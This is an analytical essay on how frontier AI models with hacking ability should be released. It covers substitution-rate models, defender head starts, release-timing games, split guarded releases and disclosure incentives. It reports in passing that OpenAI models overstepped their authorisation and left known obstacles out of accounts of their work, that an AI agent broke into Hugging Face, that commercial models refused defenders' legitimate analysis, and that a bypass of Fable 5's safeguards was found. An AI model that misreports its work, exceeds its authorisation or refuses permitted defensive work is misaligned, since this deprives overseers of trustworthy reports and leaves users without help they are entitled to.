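In general, a release adds *q*e<sup>−λ*t*</sup> to a group's expected capability at time *t*, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. If the model is equally useful to both groups, the slower group always gains more from a release. Two of Commey's counterexamples show how easily a release can fail to help defenders.

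In one case, defenders find substitutes for the model faster than adversaries do, at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2. After a year, release has added 0.82 to the adversaries' capability and 0.22 to the defenders'. In the other case, adversaries find substitutes faster, at a rate of 2 against 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders. Release then adds 0.68 to the adversaries' capability and 0.61 to the defenders', even though most adversaries would have found a substitute anyway.

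In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries than to defenders (1.10 against 0.95). Counting only this direct usefulness, a release helps adversaries more for about the first seven months and defenders more after that. Two officials could therefore agree on every rate and still disagree about release because one is worried about the next few months and the other about the next five years.

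### When open release beats control

Commey then compares controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model and chooses its users, with publishing the weights for anyone to download. He first assumes that harm rises in proportion to adversaries' capabilities and falls in proportion to defenders'.

Adversaries get the model at once if the weights are public, so their substitution rate affects only what control achieves. The faster they find substitutes, the less harm control prevents. Let Ψ(0) be the advantage of open release over control if adversaries never found a substitute, and let *h* be the harm per year from an adversary that has the model. The advantage at a rate λ<sub>S</sub> is

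Ψ(λ<sub>S</sub>) = Ψ(0) + (*h*/ρ) × λ<sub>S</sub>/(λ<sub>S</sub> + ρ).

The second term grows with λ<sub>S</sub> but never exceeds *h*/ρ. If *h* is 1 and ρ is 0.35, the limit is about 2.86. The following cases use three invented values of Ψ(0).

| Advantage of release if adversaries never find a substitute | Better policy |
|---|---|
| −3.0 | Control, at every rate |
| −2.0 | Control below a rate of 0.82, release above it |
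| +0.5 | Release, at every rate |

In the middle row, release is better if adversaries need less than about 1.2 years on average to find a substitute. The top row describes a model that opportunistic attackers would misuse heavily, or whose permanent spread would be very harmful. Releasing such a model is not justified, however quickly rival states catch up. In the bottom row, the other benefits of release are so large that release is worthwhile even if it arms adversaries that would otherwise have had no substitute.

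Where a threshold exists, it falls as defenders benefit more from wide participation, provided release lets enough additional defenders take part. Many maintainers know code that nobody else understands well, so a few selected companies running the same model can't replace them.

### Whether selected defenders finish in time

A government or developer can also choose a defender-first release, which gives selected defenders the model for a fixed period before everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* treats the length of that period as a game, but Commey asks how likely the selected defenders are to finish before adversaries find a substitute elsewhere. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the period lasts τ years, the chance is

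μ/(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>).

With slow defenders (μ = 0.5), fast adversaries (λ<sub>S</sub> = 4) and a one-year period, the chance of success is 0.110. An unlimited period would raise it only to 0.111, because adversaries usually have a substitute within a few months. Commey's baseline is far more favorable to defenders, who deploy at a rate of 2.5 per year, or in about five months on average. A one-month period then succeeds about 18% of the time, and a 1.72-year period about 72%.

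The best evidence on speed so far comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compared firms that had access to Mythos Preview with Chinese firms, which did not. Within six months, the firms with access had more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the Chinese firms, and the increase was largest for serious flaws. Some of the benefit spread to other code, because researchers displaced by the model went to look for flaws there.

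A disclosed flaw is still dangerous until users install the fix, so this evidence covers only the first part of deployment. Commey points out that the White House's announcement of its Gold Eagle clearinghouse included no figures for how long repairs take.

### Four policies compared

In his full comparison, Commey replaces proportional harm with a curve, so that a large lead for adversaries does disproportionately more harm than a small one. He also splits open release into two versions. The first has default safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Sophisticated adversaries can remove these. In the baseline, the safeguards stop 62% of opportunistic misuse but also make defenders 13% less effective. The second version has few restrictions.

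He then ranks the policies at his baseline and at 2,048 other combinations of thirteen inputs. The table shows the share of combinations in which each policy ranked first, for his main input ranges and for wider ones.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Best, main ranges | Best, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
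| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The defender-first policy narrowly outperforms the alternatives at the baseline, with a period of 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because the period is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

The shares depend heavily on the ranges, which Commey chose himself, so they are not probabilities either. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide, and the share for minimal restrictions rises from 0.5% to 10.6%. Many wins are also tiny. Of the defender-first policy's 642 wins in the main ranges, 118 were by less than 0.01.

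The share for controlled access falls from 25.3% in the quarter with the slowest adversary substitution to 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. It rises from 2.5% in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. The amount of opportunistic misuse therefore affects the case for control more than how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, at least within these ranges.

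The ranking also depends on benefits that have little to do with attackers, so it could be wrong even if all of Commey's substitution rates are right. Commey credits safeguarded open weights with 0.34 a year for benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, and controlled access with 0.08. Over all future years this difference is worth 0.26/0.35, or about 0.74. Without it, the baseline welfare of safeguarded open weights falls to about −1.85. If every policy gets the same 0.08, the defender-first policy also falls below controlled access's −1.56, and controlled access ranks first.

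### What the assumptions leave out

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but both groups often get them from the same release. Moonshot AI, for example, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later, so both groups could download the same substitute on the same day. If such releases account for 0.60 of each group's baseline rate, the averages in the access formula don't change, but the discounted time during which adversaries have a substitute and defenders have none falls from 0.45 to 0.24. Because harm grows disproportionately with the adversaries' lead, assuming independence overstates the danger of restriction in this case.

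The assumption of constant rates is also doubtful. It implies that an adversary is as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in the thirtieth, but training a comparable model takes months and then succeeds fairly suddenly. If adversaries need six months on average at a constant rate, defenders working at Commey's baseline speed finish before them within a six-month period about 50% of the time. If adversaries need exactly six months, that figure rises to about 71%. A short head start may therefore be worth more than the formula implies when adversaries mainly rely on training. It may be worth less when they mainly rely on theft, because a thief can succeed in the first week.

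In the model, an actor has either an adequate substitute or no substitute at all. Real substitutes are adequate for some tasks and poor at others. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports this pattern for an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school competition problems in mathematics, about the same as Mythos Preview. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, it scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

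Finally, each actor in Commey's model chooses its effort without regard to what the other does. In practice, adversaries have less reason to seek a substitute if defenders will soon fix the flaws it would find, and defenders can accidentally help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that measures AI progress, includes a case of this from October 2026. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Commey's model assumes that a defender who finds a fix only ever reduces harm, so it omits the harm that publishing a fix before it reaches users can create.

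Commey acknowledges these limits and describes his numbers as illustrative. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group needs to find a substitute, how quickly access turns into working protection, and how much harm casual attackers would do. He leaves to later work a model in which the players' efforts affect each other.

### Excluded defenders and casual attackers

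The case against restriction is strongest when adversaries already have a substitute. Withholding another model then does not limit them, but it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Even then, at the baseline values in Commey's formula, safeguarded open weights beat control only if they let defenders prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year, because control still prevents casual misuse and avoids the permanent loss from releasing weights.

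Woodward and Rogoyski worry that adversaries could attack a country with frontier models while another state's export decision cuts the country's defenders off from such models. A restriction by nationality, like the one in Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, could put an ally in that position.

A similar problem arose in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The company's security team wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commercial safeguards, not a government, caused this problem, and nobody has measured how often it happens. The case still shows that defenders sometimes need a model that no provider can switch off.

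In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, draws the much broader conclusion that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated in the same article, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

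*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) supports him on this point. It finds that defenders with few resources gain little from AI in the short term because they lack the staff and expertise to use it, while AI lowers the skill and money attackers need. If so, giving the hospital a model does not protect it. Commey tested this possibility by adding delays between release and effective use. At the baseline, immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first policy only if defenders used the model effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

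Supporters of restriction also reply that it mostly stops unsophisticated attackers. An opportunistic attacker with no substitute gains the model's full usefulness from a release, while a state agency may gain almost nothing. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) considers the strongest form of this reply, that the median attacker has nothing without the frontier model. It objects that policy is aimed at state-aligned groups and organised criminals, who can build software that makes a weaker model effective, and that such software becomes common once someone publishes it. But it accepts that restrictions delay attackers.

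This objection is right about the stated targets of policy, but casual attackers also matter. There may be very many of them, and small obstacles can deter them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing a model from a hosting site creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, even though copies survive elsewhere.

It is less clear how long restriction holds these attackers back. Commey's four-policy comparison assumes that controlled access keeps casual misuse at 4% of its full level forever, but anyone can eventually download another developer's open-weight model. If an adequate one appears after six months on average, there is only about a 14% chance that casual attackers are still waiting after a year, and release adds correspondingly little to what they can do. The strongest arguments for and against restriction therefore both depend on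 how soon substitutes arrive.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to measure. Researchers usually take an open model, find the closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between their releases.

| Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks | About 4 months |
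| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models on many benchmarks | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that on 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The lag for open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months from a separate set of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder.

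These figures depend on what counts as catching up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, but it would be six months if the open model had to score higher than the closed one. Epoch AI warns that its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and some developers hold back their best models.

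If these lags were adversaries' average waits, λ<sub>S</sub> would be between about 1.7 and 3 a year, much higher than Commey's 0.95. Selected defenders working at his baseline speed would then finish first only 45% to 59% of the time, however long their head start lasted. But open releases also speed up defenders. Adding 2 a year to both baseline rates cuts the adversaries' advantage in discounted access from 0.18 to about 0.02. Short lags therefore make restriction less useful for everyone, but they aren't evidence that it favours adversaries.

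The lag is also a poor measure of how long any particular group waits. A spy agency that steals the weights doesn't have to wait for an open release. A small hospital may wait much longer, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. Cheaper models narrow that difference. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, though it got less far.

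Past lags may not hold for sudden jumps in capability either. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In an early joint test, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was still significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. TechInformed reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But the agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once someone had given it a way in. Attackers who target such companies therefore already have an adequate substitute, but those who want to break into a well-defended bank may still have to wait for one.

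## When, to whom and in what form developers release

Commey asks which release policy would serve the public, but the developer usually chooses the policy and bears the losses from any delay. Whether defenders get a head start therefore depends on what the developer loses by waiting. A government can change the developer's choice by requiring a delay or penalizing some kinds of release. Besides changing the release date, developers can sell a version with safeguards, build a less dangerous model or keep a strong one for their own staff.

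### A race between attackers and defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit*, by Christoph Landolt and colleagues, treats model release as a Stackelberg game with three players. The developer moves first and commits to a window of *W* weeks during which only defenders have the new model. Attackers use the previous model until the window ends. If *W* is 0, both sides get the new model at the same time. The developer can also impose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model.

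An attacker and a defender then race to exploit or patch the same software flaws. Each takes one action a week, and the action's chance of success depends on the AI model that player uses. The attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it. The defender has to find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch, which users then take about nine weeks to install. Shipping a patch also helps the attacker, who can compare the new program with the old one and build an exploit from the difference.

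Landolt and colleagues solve this race backwards. They work out what each player would do in every possible position in week 48, the last week, then use that to calculate what each position is worth in week 47, and so on back to the start. They repeat this for each of the developer's 50 options (49 window lengths and the embargo) and pick the one with the highest payoff for the developer.

An action that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average, so the average length of each side's pipeline is the sum of its steps' average times. The table shows these totals for a single flaw, using the paper's success rates. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 came just before Mythos Preview.

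| Attacker uses | Defender uses | Weeks until exploit is ready | Weeks until patch ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer pipeline. A better model speeds up both sides, but users still take nine weeks to install a patch, so an attacker who is ready sooner has more time to attack unpatched machines.

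The longer pipeline can't fully explain the attacker's lead, because the defender ships first on average with GPT-4o and the attacker pulls ahead only with the later models. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the estimated success rate for writing exploits rises more than sixfold, while the rates for writing and testing patches roughly triple. The result therefore depends on estimates of how much each step improved.

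Despite the extra attacks, defenders' total loss falls slightly here, from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is the damage from a week's attack on completely unpatched software. Patches arrive sooner, so many of the extra attacks damage fewer machines. Still, when everyone gets the better model, defenders miss out on most of the benefit it could have given them.

With a head start, defenders in the last row of the table ship the patch a week and a half before the attacker's exploit is ready, instead of three weeks after. Attackers also take longer to derive an exploit from the patch, an average of 5.9 weeks with Opus 4.6 compared with 3.4 weeks with Mythos Preview. By the time that exploit is ready, about 65% of users have installed the patch if the attacker uses Opus 4.6, and about 38% if the attacker uses Mythos Preview. An embargo gives defenders none of these advantages because they also have to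 use the old model.

### The Mythos calibration

The developer's best window for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 weekly rounds, or about 168 days, when the attacker and defender compete over two flaws. Compared with immediate release, this window lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and the defender's loss by 3.48. Waiting itself reduces the developer's payoff by 0.05 per week, or 1.2 over the whole window.

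Anthropic actually gave its partners a much shorter head start. They got Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June, at most ten weeks later. But Fable 5 had safeguards against being used for hacking, so attackers did not get the full model on that date.

The figure of 168 days (24 weeks) depends heavily on the number of flaws in the game. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is only 12 weeks. Real defenders face far more than two. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, whereas a defender in the game, taking one action a week, could ship at most 12 patches in 48 weeks.

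The success rates come from five security experts simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which converted benchmark results into weekly chances of success. Landolt and colleagues then drew random values around these estimates, and some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the model. This is a reasonable test of whether the simulated experts' disagreements matter, but it can't reveal mistakes they all share. They probably share many, because the same model simulated all five.

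There are also no public data on the cost of delay. The value of 0.05 is from the range where the developer's best choice is neither immediate release nor an embargo. A head start for Mythos Preview was best at every cost the researchers examined, but the best length shrank as the cost rose. The case for some head start is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular length.

The game also assumes that no partner leaks. On 2 June Anthropic expanded access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Suppose each organisation has a one in 10,000 chance every week of letting an attacker use the model. Over 24 weeks, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with 50 partners and 38% with 200. Adding partners increases the number of defenders but shortens their expected head start over attackers.

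The analysis also assumes that the attacker can't get a comparable model from anyone else. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, an attacker would have an equivalent between week 17 and week 30, and the last weeks of a 24-week window might protect nobody. Commey's calculation accounts for substitutes, so extending the window adds little in that calculation when adversaries find them quickly.

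### A developer that counts only the delay

The developer in this game cares about defenders. Its payoff is

*U* = *u* − 0.05*W*,

where *u* is the defender's welfare. Take away *u* and only the cost of delay is left. The payoff is then −0.05*W*, which is highest when *W* is 0, so a developer that ignores defenders releases at once.

The formal case for an imposed window is that waiting 24 weeks raises defenders' payoff by 3.48 and lowers the developer's by 1.2. The two together gain, but the developer has no reason to wait. A penalty above 1.2 that was certain to follow early release would give it one. A developer that counts defenders' losses at a fraction *w* of their full value would prefer 24 weeks to immediate release even without a penalty if 3.48*w* exceeded 1.2, or *w* was above about 0.34.

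Anthropic gave defenders a head start before any order required it, so it evidently saw some value in doing so, whether out of concern for defenders or fear of blame. Waiting may also have cost it less than it does in the game, because a developer that can charge its partners keeps some revenue during the head start. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at more than twice what it later charged for Fable 5.

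The 30-day review in the June 2026 order comes before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", so it is not this kind of window. During the review, most defenders still have only the old model, as under an embargo. Their head start begins when the trusted partners get access, but the order doesn't set its length or, as Mondaq points out, give criteria for choosing the partners. A developer could complete the review, give its partners one day of access and then release the model to everyone.

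According to BGR, some industry officials wanted the review to last 14 days, but the dispute over its length was therefore about a different quantity from the 168 days. Even if defenders had the model for those 30 days, the game's estimates suggest that they would finish few patches. To ship a patch within four weeks, a defender with Mythos Preview has to succeed at every step on the first attempt, which has a probability of 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.37, or about 4%. Mozilla's record suggests that a good team works much faster than these estimates imply.

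A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November would make the review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day evaluation by the National Security Agency (NSA), with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would address developers' refusal to be inspected, but preventing them from rushing from inspection to general release would require a separate rule.

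### Competition over the release date

Competition increases what a developer loses by waiting. In the Mythos calibration, immediate release beats a 24-week window once the developer loses more than 3.48/24, or 0.145, per week of delay. A competitor that tripled this weekly loss from 0.05 to 0.15 could therefore make a 24-week window worse than immediate release even for a developer that fully valued defenders, though a shorter window might still be worthwhile. If the competitor released an equally strong model, attackers would have that one, so further waiting would protect nobody.

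*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models the choice of when to release as a preemption game, in which each player wants to move just before the other. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author at the University of Michigan, who labels it preliminary and incomplete. Its basic mechanism is sound, but two of its most quotable conclusions are unsound.

In a release-timing game, two developers improve their models over time, with diminishing returns. The first to release gets a share α of the market and the other gets 1 − α. If *q*(*t*) is the model's quality at time *t* and *r* is the discount rate, releasing first at time *t* is worth αe<sup>−*rt*</sup>*q*(*t*). Once one developer has released, the other can no longer be first, so it waits until the date that a monopolist would choose. The first release comes when releasing first has become worth as much as releasing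 second. Neither developer waits longer, because the other would then release first.

In Qi's example, *q*(*t*) is 1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup>, *r* is 0.1 and the time units are arbitrary. The row for a 70% first-mover share comes from the preprint, and the other rows use the same equation.

| Market share of the first to release | Time of first release | Quality, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
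| No competitor | 2.40 | 91% |
| 55% | 1.05 | 65% |
| 70% | 0.38 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 8% |

Even a small first-mover advantage more than halves development time. A rule that makes both developers wait removes the danger of being overtaken, as in the waiting game.

Qi also concludes that both developers release at the same moment, but the model's payoffs contradict this. With a 70% share for the first mover, two developers that both release at 0.38 split the market and get a payoff of about 0.15 each. Either would get 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 instead. The game therefore predicts one early release and one late one. Qi cites a burst of four releases in November 2025 as confirmation, which may well show competitive pressure but isn't evidence for this model.

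The preprint claims that a compulsory waiting period makes models worse, but its own mathematics does not support this. Qi assumes that developers must stop improving a model when they submit it for review, as drug companies must with a drug, and argues that they would submit earlier to keep the same release date. But a delay of Δ multiplies the value of leading and the value of following by the same factor, e<sup>−*r*Δ</sup>, which cancels when a developer compares the two. Developers should therefore submit at the same stage as before and release the same model Δ later. Qi cancels the factor in the appendix but then concludes the opposite. A waiting period may do other kinds of harm, but this argument is not a reason to oppose the 30-day review.

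The preprint assumes that a better model does less harm. This fits a chatbot that makes dangerous mistakes, but a model that finds software flaws becomes more useful to attackers as it improves. More development time makes such a model safer only if the developer spends that time on safeguards.

### When a penalty changes what developers publish

Developers also choose how much of a model to publish. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies rules like the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some duties. Such rules reward openness, while access restrictions usually discourage it. In both cases, the government sets a threshold and a penalty, and the developer decides whether to comply.

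In their model, the developer picks a level of openness between 0 and 1. If it falls short of a threshold θ, it pays a penalty *p*. A specialist firm then adapts the model, and the two share the revenue. Opening the model costs the developer licence fees and the work of documenting it, but improves its reputation and saves it the expense of running the model for customers. The developer keeps the model closed if

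*p* < θ(δ + α<sub>0</sub>/α<sub>1</sub> − ε − *c*)α<sub>1</sub>.

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, α<sub>0</sub> and α<sub>1</sub> are the model's performance before and after adaptation, ε is the gain in reputation and *c* is the running cost. The right-hand side is what the developer loses by opening up as far as the threshold.

Suppose performance is 1 before and after adaptation, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15 and *c* is 0.01. A closed model then earns the developer 0.49 without any rule, and opening it to the threshold costs 1.34θ.

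| Threshold | Penalty | Payoff if open | Payoff if closed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.29 | Stays closed and pays |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.19 | Opens to the threshold |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.18 | 0.19 | Stays closed and pays |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.18 | −0.11 | Withdraws the model |

A slightly larger penalty changes the developer's decision when the threshold is low, but no penalty of any size produces an open model when the threshold is high. In that case, a moderate penalty only costs the developer money, and a large one drives the model off the market. To get any openness, the regulator has to lower the threshold.

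Developers also lose more by opening a stronger model, because it would have earned more in licence fees. A fixed penalty can therefore change what developers of weak models do, while developers of strong models treat it as a business expense, so Qiu and colleagues recommend scaling penalties to the model.

The same reasoning works in reverse for a government that wants to limit openness. A developer that wants to publish its weights will hold back if the penalty exceeds what publication is worth to it, and otherwise will publish and pay the penalty. The model can't be used to determine where the limit should be, because it leaves out harm from misuse and competition between developers. It predicts that a developer that complies will usually be exactly as open as the limit allows.

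### A guarded version beside a fuller one

In the simplest release games, a developer either releases a model or withholds it. In June 2026 Anthropic did both with the same model, selling it to everyone as Fable 5 and offering it only to selected defenders as Mythos 5. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to distill the model (train another model on its answers), the older Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

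Withholding only the blocked areas removes most of the developer's cost of a head start. If those areas hold a tenth of the model's commercial value, withholding them for 24 weeks costs 0.12 in the Mythos calibration, compared with 1.2 for withholding the whole model. The developer can therefore keep attackers on the older model for much longer.

Releasing a guarded version works only while the safeguards hold, because anyone who gets around them gains the new model's abilities at once. At launch, Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Three days later, a reported bypass led to the Commerce Department's order. A guarded version lets a developer earn money sooner, but it also gives officials a public product to object to.

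OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and planned to reach paying customers within days, according to its announcement of the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to offer less restrictive safeguards through a separate programme.

The evidence is mixed on whether the split release of Fable 5 was a response to the government. In April, before the June order, Anthropic said it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. Fable 5 also blocks requests in biology and chemistry, which a developer concerned only with the order would have had little reason to do, because the order's classified test covers only hacking.

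Anthropic planned to widen access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government", and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported the government's part in its deployment. Officials may therefore have had more influence over who got the fuller version than over the decision to have two versions. The clearest effect on the product itself came later, when Anthropic added a classifier during the export control.

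The most useful evidence that officials influenced the release of GPT-6 Astra would be a record of them asking for the split, or a change in the public version's limits soon after their demands changed. If OpenAI sets similar limits on products that no government reviews, that would suggest it has its own reasons for them.

Competition should make split releases less cautious over time. Qi extends the preemption game to a developer that releases narrowly, learns about the risks and then expands. Starting narrowly is worth more when the possible harm is very uncertain, but a large reward for being first shortens the narrow stage. Here too, a rule that applied to every developer would reduce the pressure to expand early.

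### Staying below the threshold

A developer can also avoid a restriction by building a model that it doesn't cover. Makers of chips and web browsers have designed products to fit legal limits, and a developer could similarly remove hacking material from its training data. This would make the model weaker, whereas hiding an ability during a test would not.

Suppose a model that scores above 60 on a hacking test must undergo a review that costs its developer 3, and the developer loses 0.5 in sales for each point it removes from the score. A developer whose model would score 64 lowers the score to 60, because this loses only 2. One whose model would score 70 would lose 5, so it accepts the review. If many developers behaved this way, scores would cluster at or just below 60, with a gap between 60 and 66. The same pattern before the rule existed, or on tests that no rule uses, would suggest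 another cause.

The June order makes this harder because its test is secret. But it lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, and each answer reveals something about the threshold. If the threshold were on a scale from 0 to 100, seven well-chosen questions would locate it to within a point. A developer would have to submit many versions of a model, know how each would score and avoid suspicion, so in practice it would probably learn much less.

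Leading developers do not seem to be limiting their models' hacking ability. Anthropic advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model, and OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as its most capable models for cybersecurity. Smaller developers have more reason to stay below the threshold for review, because a review takes a larger share of their staff and money. But staying below it may not keep the government away. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a top NSA official said the agency wants access to "all" AI models.

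### Withholding a model and using it internally

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported the decision as a response to security concerns. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI itself said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off their internet access.

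No public evidence shows that an official asked for this. OpenAI complained about how the model behaved, whereas the government's framework measures how well a model can hack. If OpenAI had been responding to the government, we would expect a request before the decision, a defect of the kind the official test measures, and a release soon after approval. A developer may still fix a problem partly because it fears what officials would do if they found it first. Outsiders could not then tell safety reasons from fear of a restriction, because both would lead to the same decision.

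OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the AI commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. The new model may still be better than the one it replaced, and OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The timing is consistent with a race between developers, but a single release date is weak evidence of one.

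A developer can still use a model that it withholds from customers. OpenAI had already been using the GPT-6.2 models internally, under controls similar to those for outside users. GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to reach the "High" level on its scale for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to help with AI research. The more useful a model is for research, the more its developer gains from it without selling it.

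Restrictions can make keeping a model in-house more attractive. Suppose a developer would earn 10 by selling a model and lose 3 through a review. As in the June bargaining game, it would also face a chance *q* of losing 40 to a control even after cooperating. Selling is worthwhile only if 10 − 3 − 40*q* is positive, so *q* must be below 17.5%. If competitors could also learn from the released model, reducing the developer's research lead by an amount worth 2, the limit would fall to 12.5%. Above the limit, the developer keeps the model in-house.

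The June order's 30-day period comes before a planned release to trusted partners, so it never starts for a developer that plans no release. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic went further by covering the company's own foreign employees. A similar letter about an unreleased model could disrupt research at any developer with an international staff.

If the time between a model's first internal use and its release grew, that would suggest that restrictions were leading developers to keep models in-house for longer, particularly if it grew only for models that the government wanted to review. Safety testing also delays release, so researchers would need to compare these models with similar ones that were not subject to review. They would also need to know when internal use began, which developers have little reason to publish.

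## What developers tell a government that can restrict them

A developer that keeps a model in-house also controls what outsiders learn about it. Even when it plans a release, it knows more about the model than its customers or the government do. It wants customers to think the model is capable, so that they will pay more, and officials to think it is safe, so that they are less likely to restrict it. These aims can conflict. The ability to find software flaws, for example, attracts customers but worries officials.

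Economists began to model this kind of problem around 1980. They found early on that a seller often can't hide bad news, because buyers treat its silence as bad news.

### Why silence looks bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a merchant selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The merchant may keep quiet about the number but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a merchant with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The merchant therefore does best by stating the true number.

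Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for what he calls a persuasion game, and mentions a regulated firm facing its regulator as one example. Suppose that models have a danger level of 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. Every developer can prove its model's level and wants the government's estimate to be as low as possible. If nobody discloses anything, the government estimates every model at the average, 2. Developers with level 1 models therefore prove their level to get a lower estimate. Only developers with level 2 and 3 models then stay silent, and the average level of their models is 2.5, so those with level 2 models also do better by proving it. That leaves only developers with level 3 models silent, and the government can infer their level from their silence. This process is called unravelling.

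Unravelling can happen without a disclosure law, but only if the government knows that the developer has the evidence. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his game can detect any withholding, as if the seller could prove that it had reported everything it knew. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers nevertheless withhold information. His best-known explanation is that some managers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it.

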